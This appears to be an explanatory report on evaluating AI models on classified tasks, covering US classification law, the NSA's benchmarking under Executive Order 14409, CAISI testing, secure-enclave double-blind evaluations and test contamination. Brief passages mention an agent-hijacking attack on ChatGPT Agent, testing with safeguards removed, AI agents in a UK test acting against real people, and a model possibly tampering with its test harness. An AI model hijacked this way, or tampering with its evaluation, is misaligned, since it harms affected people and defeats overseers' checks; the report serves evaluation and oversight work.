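# Evaluating AI models on classified tasks

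## What a classified evaluation is and who runs one

A classified evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which some part is secret by law. The secret part may be the tasks, the scoring, the score that triggers official action, the results, or the government's intended use for the model. Every such test involves a vendor, the company that built the model and would have to repair it, and an evaluator, the agency or team that holds the secret tasks and runs the test. Neither the vendor nor the public can usually see the questions the model got wrong, although the vendor often can in an ordinary evaluation.

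Agencies run classified evaluations because some of what they want to know about a model involves matters they already keep secret, such as the weak points of a military network or the design of a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the practice became presidential policy on 2 June 2026, when Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gives the deciding role in a classified test of hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with vendors. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

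### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation begins with a set of tasks. A task can be a question with a short answer or a long piece of work, such as navigating a simulated company network to fetch a file that only an administrator can open. The answer key is the set of responses that the evaluator counts as correct. The network task is simple to score because the model either returns the file's contents or does not. Open questions are harder to score because two answers can express the same meaning in different words, so the evaluator needs human experts or a second model to decide whether a response matches the key. Both make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the score.

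The harness is the software, tools and settings that the evaluator uses to give the model a task and score the result. It sets how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and whether it can run code. It can also determine whether the model attempts the task at all. Vendors train their models to refuse to help with attacks, so a test of the public version measures both the model's ability and its refusals. For this reason, developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

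The score summarizes a model's performance across all tasks, and the threshold is the score at which the government treats a model differently. Suppose a model completes 130 of 200 hacking tasks, a score of 65 percent, and the threshold is 60 percent. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the evaluator might have written, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 200, or about 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 58 to 72 percent, which includes the threshold, so the same model could have scored below 60 percent on another 200 tasks of the same kind. Someone who learns only that the model was "over" the threshold cannot tell whether the result was this uncertain.

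Apart from national security concerns, evaluators have reason to hide their tasks because of contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies of them enter the enormous collections of text that models learn from. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, which inflates its score.

### What classification means in US law

*Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans and weapons systems, intelligence methods and cryptology, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.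 The official must also expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must not classify the information.

Under these conditions, the government can classify a vendor's own test questions only if it owns or controls them or had someone write them on its behalf, however dangerous they are. Classifying tasks gives some protection against contamination, but preventing contamination is not one of the eight categories, so an agency needs a separate national security ground. An agency may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the items do not. For example, three hundred hacking puzzles from public sources could make a classified test if the selection showed which skills the NSA worries about and that knowledge would itself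 damage national security.

The three classification levels differ in the harm that an official expects from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see material at any level, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need to know is a decision within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information for an authorized government function. Even a vendor's engineer with a Top Secret clearance cannot see the tasks her company's model failed until an official decides that she needs them.

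Anyone who paraphrases or summarizes classified material must also carry its markings over to the new document, so a failure report that describes a secret task is normally as secret as the task. Under the order, if only a small portion of a document is secret, the drafter should, whenever practicable, put that portion in a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate. The classifying official also sets a date or an event for release, with ten years as the default and 25 as the normal limit. Ten years is a very long time in this field, but an agency could choose an event instead and mark a test set for release once the agency stops using it.

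The 2009 order leaves nuclear weapons data, which it calls Restricted Data, to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Lawyers often describe such data as "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide so. A model's answer to a weapons question might therefore be Restricted Data, whoever wrote the question. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's model Claude on nuclear questions, works under the Act.

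The White House order of 2009 also forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or organization, or to restrain competition. An agency that ran a test with a faulty answer key may not classify the result because the fault is embarrassing, and it may not hide one vendor's poor score to protect that vendor against its rivals. Officials who break the rule knowingly or negligently face sanctions up to removal. In practice the ban depends on insiders who are willing to object, because the formal right to challenge a classification belongs to authorized holders, meaning people who already have lawful access. They can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A vendor or a citizen can ask for a declassification review, but has to do so without having seen the file.

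### Private test sets and classified ones

Many tests are withheld without being classified. A private test set consists of items that the owner chooses to keep from vendors and the public. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a program that grades models on reserved data. The program is starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. CAISI also borrows private tests from others. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list access to private benchmarks among the benefits of its research agreements, whose partners include the evaluation group METR, the company Scale AI and the research organization RAND. Other tests use sequestered data, which are real operational data that a testing body holds and runs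 vendors' systems on without letting the vendors see them.

A private test and a classified one can look alike to the vendor, who sees a score but not the questions, but the owner of a private test is freer to share it. The owner can show a failed item to the vendor's engineers the same afternoon, lend the set to a university for checking, or publish everything once it has served its purpose, limited mainly by contracts and the owner's own caution. The holder of a classified set can show or lend it only to cleared recipients with a need to know, must have it formally declassified before publishing it, and faces sanctions for careless disclosure. Classification is therefore worth these restrictions when the content of the tasks would do harm in the wrong hands, while a private set is better if the only aim is to prevent contamination.

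Some parts of a test can be secret while others are not. An evaluator could publish the tasks and hide the threshold, or use harmless tasks to judge a model for a secret purpose. The table shows how the general rules ordinarily apply to each part, though an agency can relax or tighten them in a particular case.

| Part of the test | Usual reason for secrecy | Evaluator | Cleared vendor staff | Other vendor staff | Legislators | Public |
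|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | They describe real weaknesses, weapons or intelligence methods | Yes | With need to know | No | Classified briefing | No |
| Answer key | A correct answer may be the dangerous knowledge itself | Yes | With need to know; seldom granted | No | Classified briefing | No |
| Scoring method | It reveals which skills the government fears and how a model could appear to lack them | Yes | With need to know | An outline, if released | Classified briefing | An outline, if released |
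| Threshold | A vendor could tune a model to finish just below it | Yes | With need to know | Perhaps which side their model fell on | Classified briefing | No |
| Results | They show what a named model can do and against which targets | Yes | As far as the agency shares them | Unclassified summary, if any | Unclassified report with classified annex | Unclassified summary, if any |
| Intended use | It reveals military plans or intelligence activities | As far as the test requires | With need to know | No | Classified briefing | No |

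The entries for legislators assume that the agency is willing to brief them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that five Democratic senators asked for such an arrangement on 3 August 2026, when they wrote to the administration requesting an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. The row on intended use matters for test design as well as confidentiality. In a proper operational test, the users try a system under realistic conditions, separately from the developer's own tests. Someone who may not know what the users do would find such a test difficult to design.

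### The NSA's test under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework, in consultation with White House officials and NIST. The benchmarking process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". The framework is for dealing with the vendors of such models. Neither covers biological, chemical or nuclear dangers.

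A vendor that takes part would first ask the government, while the model is still in development, whether it counts as covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model is covered, the vendor can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the vendor and the government choose together. The 30-day limit applies to the period before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry objected that this would slow products down.

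The 30-day window applies to models that are already covered, but the NSA can hardly decide whether a model is covered without testing it. The text doesn't specify how much access the agency gets for that first test, or for how long, and leaves both to the framework.

After a test, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for this and does not expressly make any official responsible for deciding what is appropriate, and its final section rules out any right that a vendor could enforce in court. Section 3 also disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. If the NSA found something alarming on day 29, nothing in that section would allow it to stop the release. The government does have other means, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional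 Research Service, notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Campus Technology lists procurement, research funding and export controls as other pressures that could make a voluntary test hard to decline.

Critics have focused on the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray observed that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet it, and that the criteria do not go through the public comment process normally used for federal standards. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch an error. The second objection is more serious for anyone who has to judge a result. A vendor can accept an unknown threshold if it trusts the measurement,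 but it has little reason to trust a measurement that only the evaluator has checked.

Officials met or nearly met the deadline. On 3 August, a White House official said that the tests were final but gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, the administration went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

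It is unclear how much testing has taken place. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, on the agency's wish for access to models across the market, but he did not name any company that had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" can mean use of a model through the vendor's own service, a copy inside a government system, or access for testing the security of classified networks. The vendor can observe far more under some of these arrangements than others. The White House has told developers that the program excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The NSA can test such a model without the vendor's permission once it is released, but the program doesn't give it earlier access.

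### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's arrangement for classified testing is older and relies on agreements with individual vendors. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The agreements allow CAISI to examine models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

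NIST says the new agreements "support testing in classified environments". A classified environment is a set of rooms and machines approved for secret material, but the tests run there do not necessarily have secret tasks. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified, so the total is evidence of experience in testing models but little evidence of experience with classified tests.

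Secret tasks would come largely from other agencies, which CAISI works with through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The government formed the taskforce in November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce's scope is wider than that of Executive Order 14409 and includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop tests together and carry out joint assessments. According to the NIST slides, one aim is to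 share findings with the national security agencies that can use them.

The division of labor between the two bodies has since become somewhat clearer on paper. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to coordinate with the defense and intelligence agencies on methods. This most likely means that the center remains the vendors' point of contact while the NSA and the Energy Department hold the secret tasks. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House was reining in the center, although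 NIST's news list still shows work on Chinese models from later that summer.

### Comparable tests in other countries

The closest foreign counterpart is Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates the hacking ability of advanced models and publishes much of what it finds. It also has ties to the secret parts of government. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre helped it tighten its security after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. British counterparts of the NSA also had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the institute, according to Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. It is unclear from either account whether British agencies gave the model classified tasks. Public cooperation between countries concerns evaluation methods.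 For example, Singapore's institute hosts a guide to automated evaluations by the international network NAAIMES (2026). The guide does not cover tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, which is the form that much hacking evaluation takes.

### Three practical problems

Outsiders cannot repeat a classified test. In the draft guidance behind NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI included reproducibility among the aims it set for evaluators, along with validity and transparency. By repeating a test, other laboratories would ordinarily discover errors such as a wrong answer key or a harness that cut the model off too early. When the test is secret, only the few people with access can check for these errors, and most of them may belong to the agency that wrote the test.

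An evaluator may be allowed to tell a vendor that its model gave dangerous help, but not to show it the question or the answer. The vendor then knows the model has a fault but not which behavior to change. The evaluator can write a synthetic prompt, an unclassified question that resembles the classified one, but a fix that works on the substitute may not work on the original.

Secrecy only partly protects a classified test. A model has to read every task it attempts, so the model and the tasks must be on the same machine, and the people who run that machine may learn about either. Researchers elsewhere may also publish the technique that a secret task depends on, and later models will train on what they publish. Under the 2009 order, even a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a test set may still be classified Secret after the newest models have learned its answers.

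## Getting the model and the secret tasks into one place

In a classified evaluation, one machine must hold both the secret tasks and the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that make up the model. Neither the evaluator nor the vendor likes to supply its half. Sending classified tasks to the vendor's machines discloses them to people who may have no clearance. The weights are the vendor's most valuable property, and a thief could run them without any safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements handle this conflict badly and neglect the evaluator's secrets in particular. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

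### Four arrangements and whom each party must trust

| Arrangement | Who runs the machine | What the evaluator must trust | What the vendor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's ordinary interface | Vendor | The vendor will not read, keep or train on the tasks, and is serving the model it names | The evaluator will not misuse the model or work out its design from the answers |
| Vendor's service without logs | Vendor | The vendor's systems and staff keep the promise to store nothing | The evaluator will not misuse the model or work out its design from the answers |
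| Copy on a government classified network | Government or a cleared contractor | The copy is the model that the vendor sells or plans to release | Nobody with access will copy the weights or use them beyond the agreed purpose |
| Secure enclave | A cloud company or either party | The chip makers, the software inside the enclave and whoever checks the attestation | The chip makers, the same software and checker, and test code that cannot leak the weights |

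The vendor receives every task sent through the ordinary interface as plain text. The interface therefore can't be used for classified tasks, because the federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart E—Safeguarding* forbid holders of classified information from sending it over unsecured circuits. The interface also has drawbacks for unclassified tests. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that rate limits may leave too few runs for a statistically sound result, and that the refusals built into a public model are a separate problem.

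A promise to keep no logs covers what happens to the tasks after the model has answered. Such promises and the contracts behind them have a good record, according to Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask and colleagues still worry that a stray copy of the tasks could accidentally end up in later training data and inflate future scores. The evaluator would probably not notice, because it cannot inspect the vendor's systems. In a classified test, the promise also doesn't solve the legal problem, because the tasks would still pass through machines that the government has not approved, controlled by staff who may not be cleared.

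Running a copy of the model on a classified network keeps the tasks inside approved systems. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sets out the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold Secret information. The operator must use hardware that is dedicated to government work and physically separate from private customers' hardware, in a facility approved for classified processing. Users connect through SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or another approved circuit. The operator also needs clearances for its facility and staff, and a company without a cleared facility cannot get one until it has a contract that calls for it. A vendor new to classified work therefore cannot get everything ready before an agency asks. Agencies can save some time by sharing rooms, since federal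 regulations (eCFR) require them to accept one another's approved spaces at the same security level unless the original approval involved a waiver or exception. Top Secret work follows separate rules that the guide doesn't cover.

This arrangement lets the evaluator do the most. With the weights and the vendor's consent, it can examine the model's internal signals or train the model further to bring out a hidden ability. Charnock's group calls this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. The vendor has to accept that outsiders control a machine holding its weights and that it may never learn what they did there. Some vendors accept this, as Anthropic did when it put Claude in a Top Secret environment for nuclear testing.

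### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a processor that keeps what it runs encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe a method in which the vendor and the evaluator both send their secrets into an enclave and get back only a result.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements about itself. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, a forger could sign statements for an enclave that did not exist.

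Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician at the cloud company who looked at the memory or the disk would see only scrambled data. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and the encrypted zone can extend to NVIDIA's GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that also encrypts the connections between the main processor and the GPU and among several GPUs in one machine.

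Encryption would do little to protect the tasks if the software inside the enclave sent them to the vendor, so both parties need to know what that software is. They find out through a process called measurement. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it, beginning with the firmware and continuing through the operating system to the evaluation program. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The chip then signs the complete set of hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.

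Before sending anything secret, each party verifies the attestation's signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each party also supplies a random number that the enclave must include in the attestation, which prevents an impostor from replaying an old one. The attestation contains a public key that the enclave made when it started. The parties use that key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

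A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so the parties also need reproducible builds. The developers publish the source code and compile it so that anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file, and hence an identical hash. An evaluator, or someone it trusts, can then read the source, rebuild the program and confirm that the enclave is running it. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, the chip's microcode and security firmware, because the manufacturers keep that code closed. Both parties have to trust Intel or AMD for those layers, although they can reject a chip whose firmware is out of date.

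So far, the method protects a customer from a cloud company. A vendor and an evaluator also need protection from each other, and the code each brings may be secret, such as a vendor's program for running its model efficiently. Trask and colleagues propose that each party black out the sensitive parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each party reads the other's redacted code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. It then releases the result to whichever of them they agreed should have it. The party that rents the machine can also switch it off.

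The attestation covers only what the enclave measured. The security firm Trail of Bits found an example of this limit when it audited a WhatsApp service that runs AI models in enclaves. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the service loaded some configuration files after it had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those files to make the enclave load hostile code, and the attestation would have looked normal. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe, that had remained in the working service after its design and construction. They also describe how the problems were repaired.

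### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

The earlier trial used nothing secret. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, which develops the approval software PySyft, tried the method with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving.

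A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 put real secrets into an enclave. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not release. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, part of AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The evaluator, a nonprofit auditor called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), encrypted the prompts. The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single NVIDIA H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypted the main memory. AVERI then decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them. In a second run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.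 Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and neither evaluator could see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The paper on the pilot gives evidence about the procedure but no scores, and Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in the procedure. First, Google's program for running Gemini contained proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace with open ones in the time available, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor limit it to the agreed list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Second, nobody outside Google could reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process takes private signing keys as an input. The operating system's source is open, however, and outsiders have validated the build process. Third, Google's own services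 signed and checked the attestation.

These gaps matter more in combination. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to read a customer's data. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the vendor from which AVERI was hiding the prompts, and it ran the service that verified the enclave. The pilot is therefore good evidence that an enclave can keep test prompts from accidentally ending up in a vendor's logs and training data, but much weaker evidence that it can protect them from a vendor that sets out to steal them. An evaluator worried about theft should use a different company's cloud and check the attestation on its own equipment.

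Physical attacks are another weakness. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclave technology, excludes them from the technology's security guarantees. Someone with specialized equipment and physical access to the running machine can tap the memory connections or disturb the chip's voltage. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks, including TEE.Fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM. AMD has since added a check against BadRAM's method, but attestation still cannot remove the advantage that the building's owner gets from physical access.

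Scale is still a problem, though a smaller one than it looks. The encryption slows a GPU by less than 5 percent, according to an NVIDIA figure cited by Trask and colleagues, who consider legal agreements and code review the bigger burden. But the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was more than a year old at the time of the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*. The largest models need many machines working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. The pilot also involved only prompts and answers, whereas a hacking test would need a whole simulated network inside the encrypted zone. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its harness, because the hash would no longer match. But in the procedure they describe, the machine measures software as it loads, so catching a change made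 during a test would require further measurements while the test ran.

### Why an enclave in a commercial cloud is not enough for classified tasks

Isaac and his Google colleagues suggest double-blind tests for "highly sensitive evaluations, such as those used for cybersecurity or by government bodies". But encrypted memory doesn't by itself make it lawful to run classified tasks on a commercial machine. The processor has to decrypt the tasks to work on them, so the machine processes classified information even if its operator can't read it. Federal regulations (eCFR) require agency heads to protect that information according to national policies for classified computer systems. For Secret information in a Defense Department cloud, all of DISA's requirements therefore still apply, including dedicated hardware, an approved building, a private connection and cleared staff.

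AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has approval at Impact Level 2 for its ordinary regions in the eastern and western United States. That level covers unclassified information that needs little protection. AWS has a separate Secret Region for Secret information, approved at Impact Level 6. An enclave in one of the ordinary regions would still be in a region approved at Level 2, not at the level required for Secret information.

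The regulations let an agency head adopt alternative protective measures to meet an operational need, provided they are sufficient to deter and detect disclosure. Unless the measures are a temporary, one-off arrangement, the agency must document them and send the description to the government's Information Security Oversight Office. An enclave might be one of these measures, but it would be hard to justify in a commercial building because the technology is not guaranteed to withstand an attacker with access to the hardware.

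An enclave inside an approved government facility is more promising. The building, the network and the clearances would protect the tasks, while the enclave would protect the weights from the government's own administrators. But the 2024 trial relied on attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which a closed network could not reach, so the facility would need a local checker that the vendor trusted. The government would also have physical possession of the chips, so the enclave would give the vendor very little protection against the NSA itself, though it would give a lot against a careless administrator or a thief with stolen passwords.

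### How the tested model can differ from the one in use

Whichever arrangement the parties choose, the model they test may not be the model that people use. The simplest difference is the version. A copy on a closed network stays the same until someone installs a new one, while the vendor may update its public service every few weeks. A model tested before release may also change before the public gets it. Names don't reliably identify versions. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* explains that the company had to rename an earlier model because two versions had the same name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to a model, its software or its users' behavior can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks.

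Evaluators also often test a version of the model without its safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Britain's institute tested these "helpful-only" versions when it examined GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological risks. Their scores estimate what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, but overstate what an ordinary user could get. An evaluator that needs both figures has to run the test twice.

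A closed network tends to push the score the other way, because the model cannot look up a software manual or search for a recently published weakness, as a real attacker's model could. It may also lack tools that come with the commercial product, such as a web browser or a place to run code. Testing without these can hide dangers as well as abilities. Burges Salmon describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and took control in about half of its attempts. A tester with only the model's weights would probably have missed them, because they depended on the product built around the model.

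Small choices in the harness can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each hacking task on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Its expected score is 20 percent if the harness allows one attempt, but 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, if the harness allows five and counts any success. With a threshold of 60 percent, the government would treat the same model as ordinary in the first test and dangerous in the second. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, can also affect the result. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a case in which an auditor treats a model with one system prompt as representative, and the company later changes the prompt.

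A shortage of time makes all these differences worse. Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's institute and the evaluation group Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days, or about 21 business days, which falls in the longest category of their classification (more than 20 business days). If the evaluator has to install the model on a classified network during that time, it has less time to find out whether a low score comes from the model or from a badly configured tool.

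These errors do not reliably cancel out. An evaluator who removes the safeguards and cuts off the web gets a score that could be too high or too low for the model in use, and cannot tell which without further runs.

### What to record about the tested model

Vendors already write down part of what is needed. For its own tests, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* lists the model's identifier, the sampling settings (which control how much randomness goes into the answers) and the number of attempts. A classified evaluation needs a fuller record, because so few people will be able to reconstruct the test later. It should include:

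- the exact version identifier, with a hash of the weights, and the date on which the vendor supplied them;
- the version in public or government use on the day of the test, and every known difference from the tested one;
- the safeguards that were active, and whether the evaluator repeated the test with the normal ones in place;
- the system prompt, the sampling settings and any limit on how long the model could reason;
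- the tools, web access, working time and number of attempts, together with the version of the harness;
- the access arrangement, the operator of the machine and, for an enclave, the attestation and the name of whoever checked it;
- the changes that would make the result out of date, such as a new model version or a new tool;
- the place where the tested copy remains available for a repeat run, and until when.

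The evaluator will usually have to take the vendor's word for some of these entries, but an enclave can reduce the number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. An evaluator could ask for such a policy in a classified test and compare the attested hash of the weights with that of the released model. A mismatch would show that the files differ, but not whether the difference affects the score.

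## Keeping the test out of the training data

Even when the evaluator has the right model on an approved machine, contamination can inflate the score. This usually happens by accident. Vendors train models on text from much of the public web, where people post test questions, discuss the answers and copy both into new collections. Vendors commonly search their training text for passages that match known tests and delete them, but the search can miss reworded questions. They can't run this search for a secret test because they don't have the questions.

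### How much contamination inflates a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination most directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, by contaminating models on purpose. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions instead of multiple-choice answers. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the score, but at around 100 copies it jumped to its maximum.

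The models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics from them. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models. But that level was close to zero, so these models had almost no ability that contamination could have strengthened. The largest had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. A leading model may both remember a problem and be able to solve it, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how memory and ability would combine.

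The number of copies is also hard to translate to a commercial model. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 percent of the training text. It is hard to imagine an accident giving a secret test that large a share of a commercial model's training text. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies, and vendors commonly train for much longer than the experiment's basic setting. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

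A single copy barely moved the score, but it lowered the model's loss on the MATH solutions. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The team estimated the lowest loss that clean training could ever reach on those solutions, and almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below that estimate. An evaluator that holds a model's weights can also measure loss, and may be able to detect contamination before it affects the score.

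Long memorized solutions were easier to disrupt than short ones. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more random. In the largest model, trained on 316 copies of the test, raising it from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens. A model would therefore find it hard to recite the solution to a hacking task that takes hundreds of steps. But evaluators often score such a task by checking for a short string in one file, and a model can easily memorize that string. Evaluators can generate a new string for each run, although the model may still remember where the network's weak point is.

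Earlier researchers looked for accidental contamination in models that vendors had already released. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 open models using MATH and GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Both sets have separate training and test portions. The researchers had ChatGPT reword the items and compared how well each model predicted the original and reworded text, since a model that predicts the original much better has probably seen it.

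About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the training portions, which is legitimate, though vendors often don't disclose it. There was less evidence of training on test questions, though the small model Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every sampled five-token passage in 25 of MATH's test items. Trask and colleagues cite this work as strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half the models, which overstates what it found about test questions. The method also cannot easily distinguish a model trained on both portions from one trained on neither.

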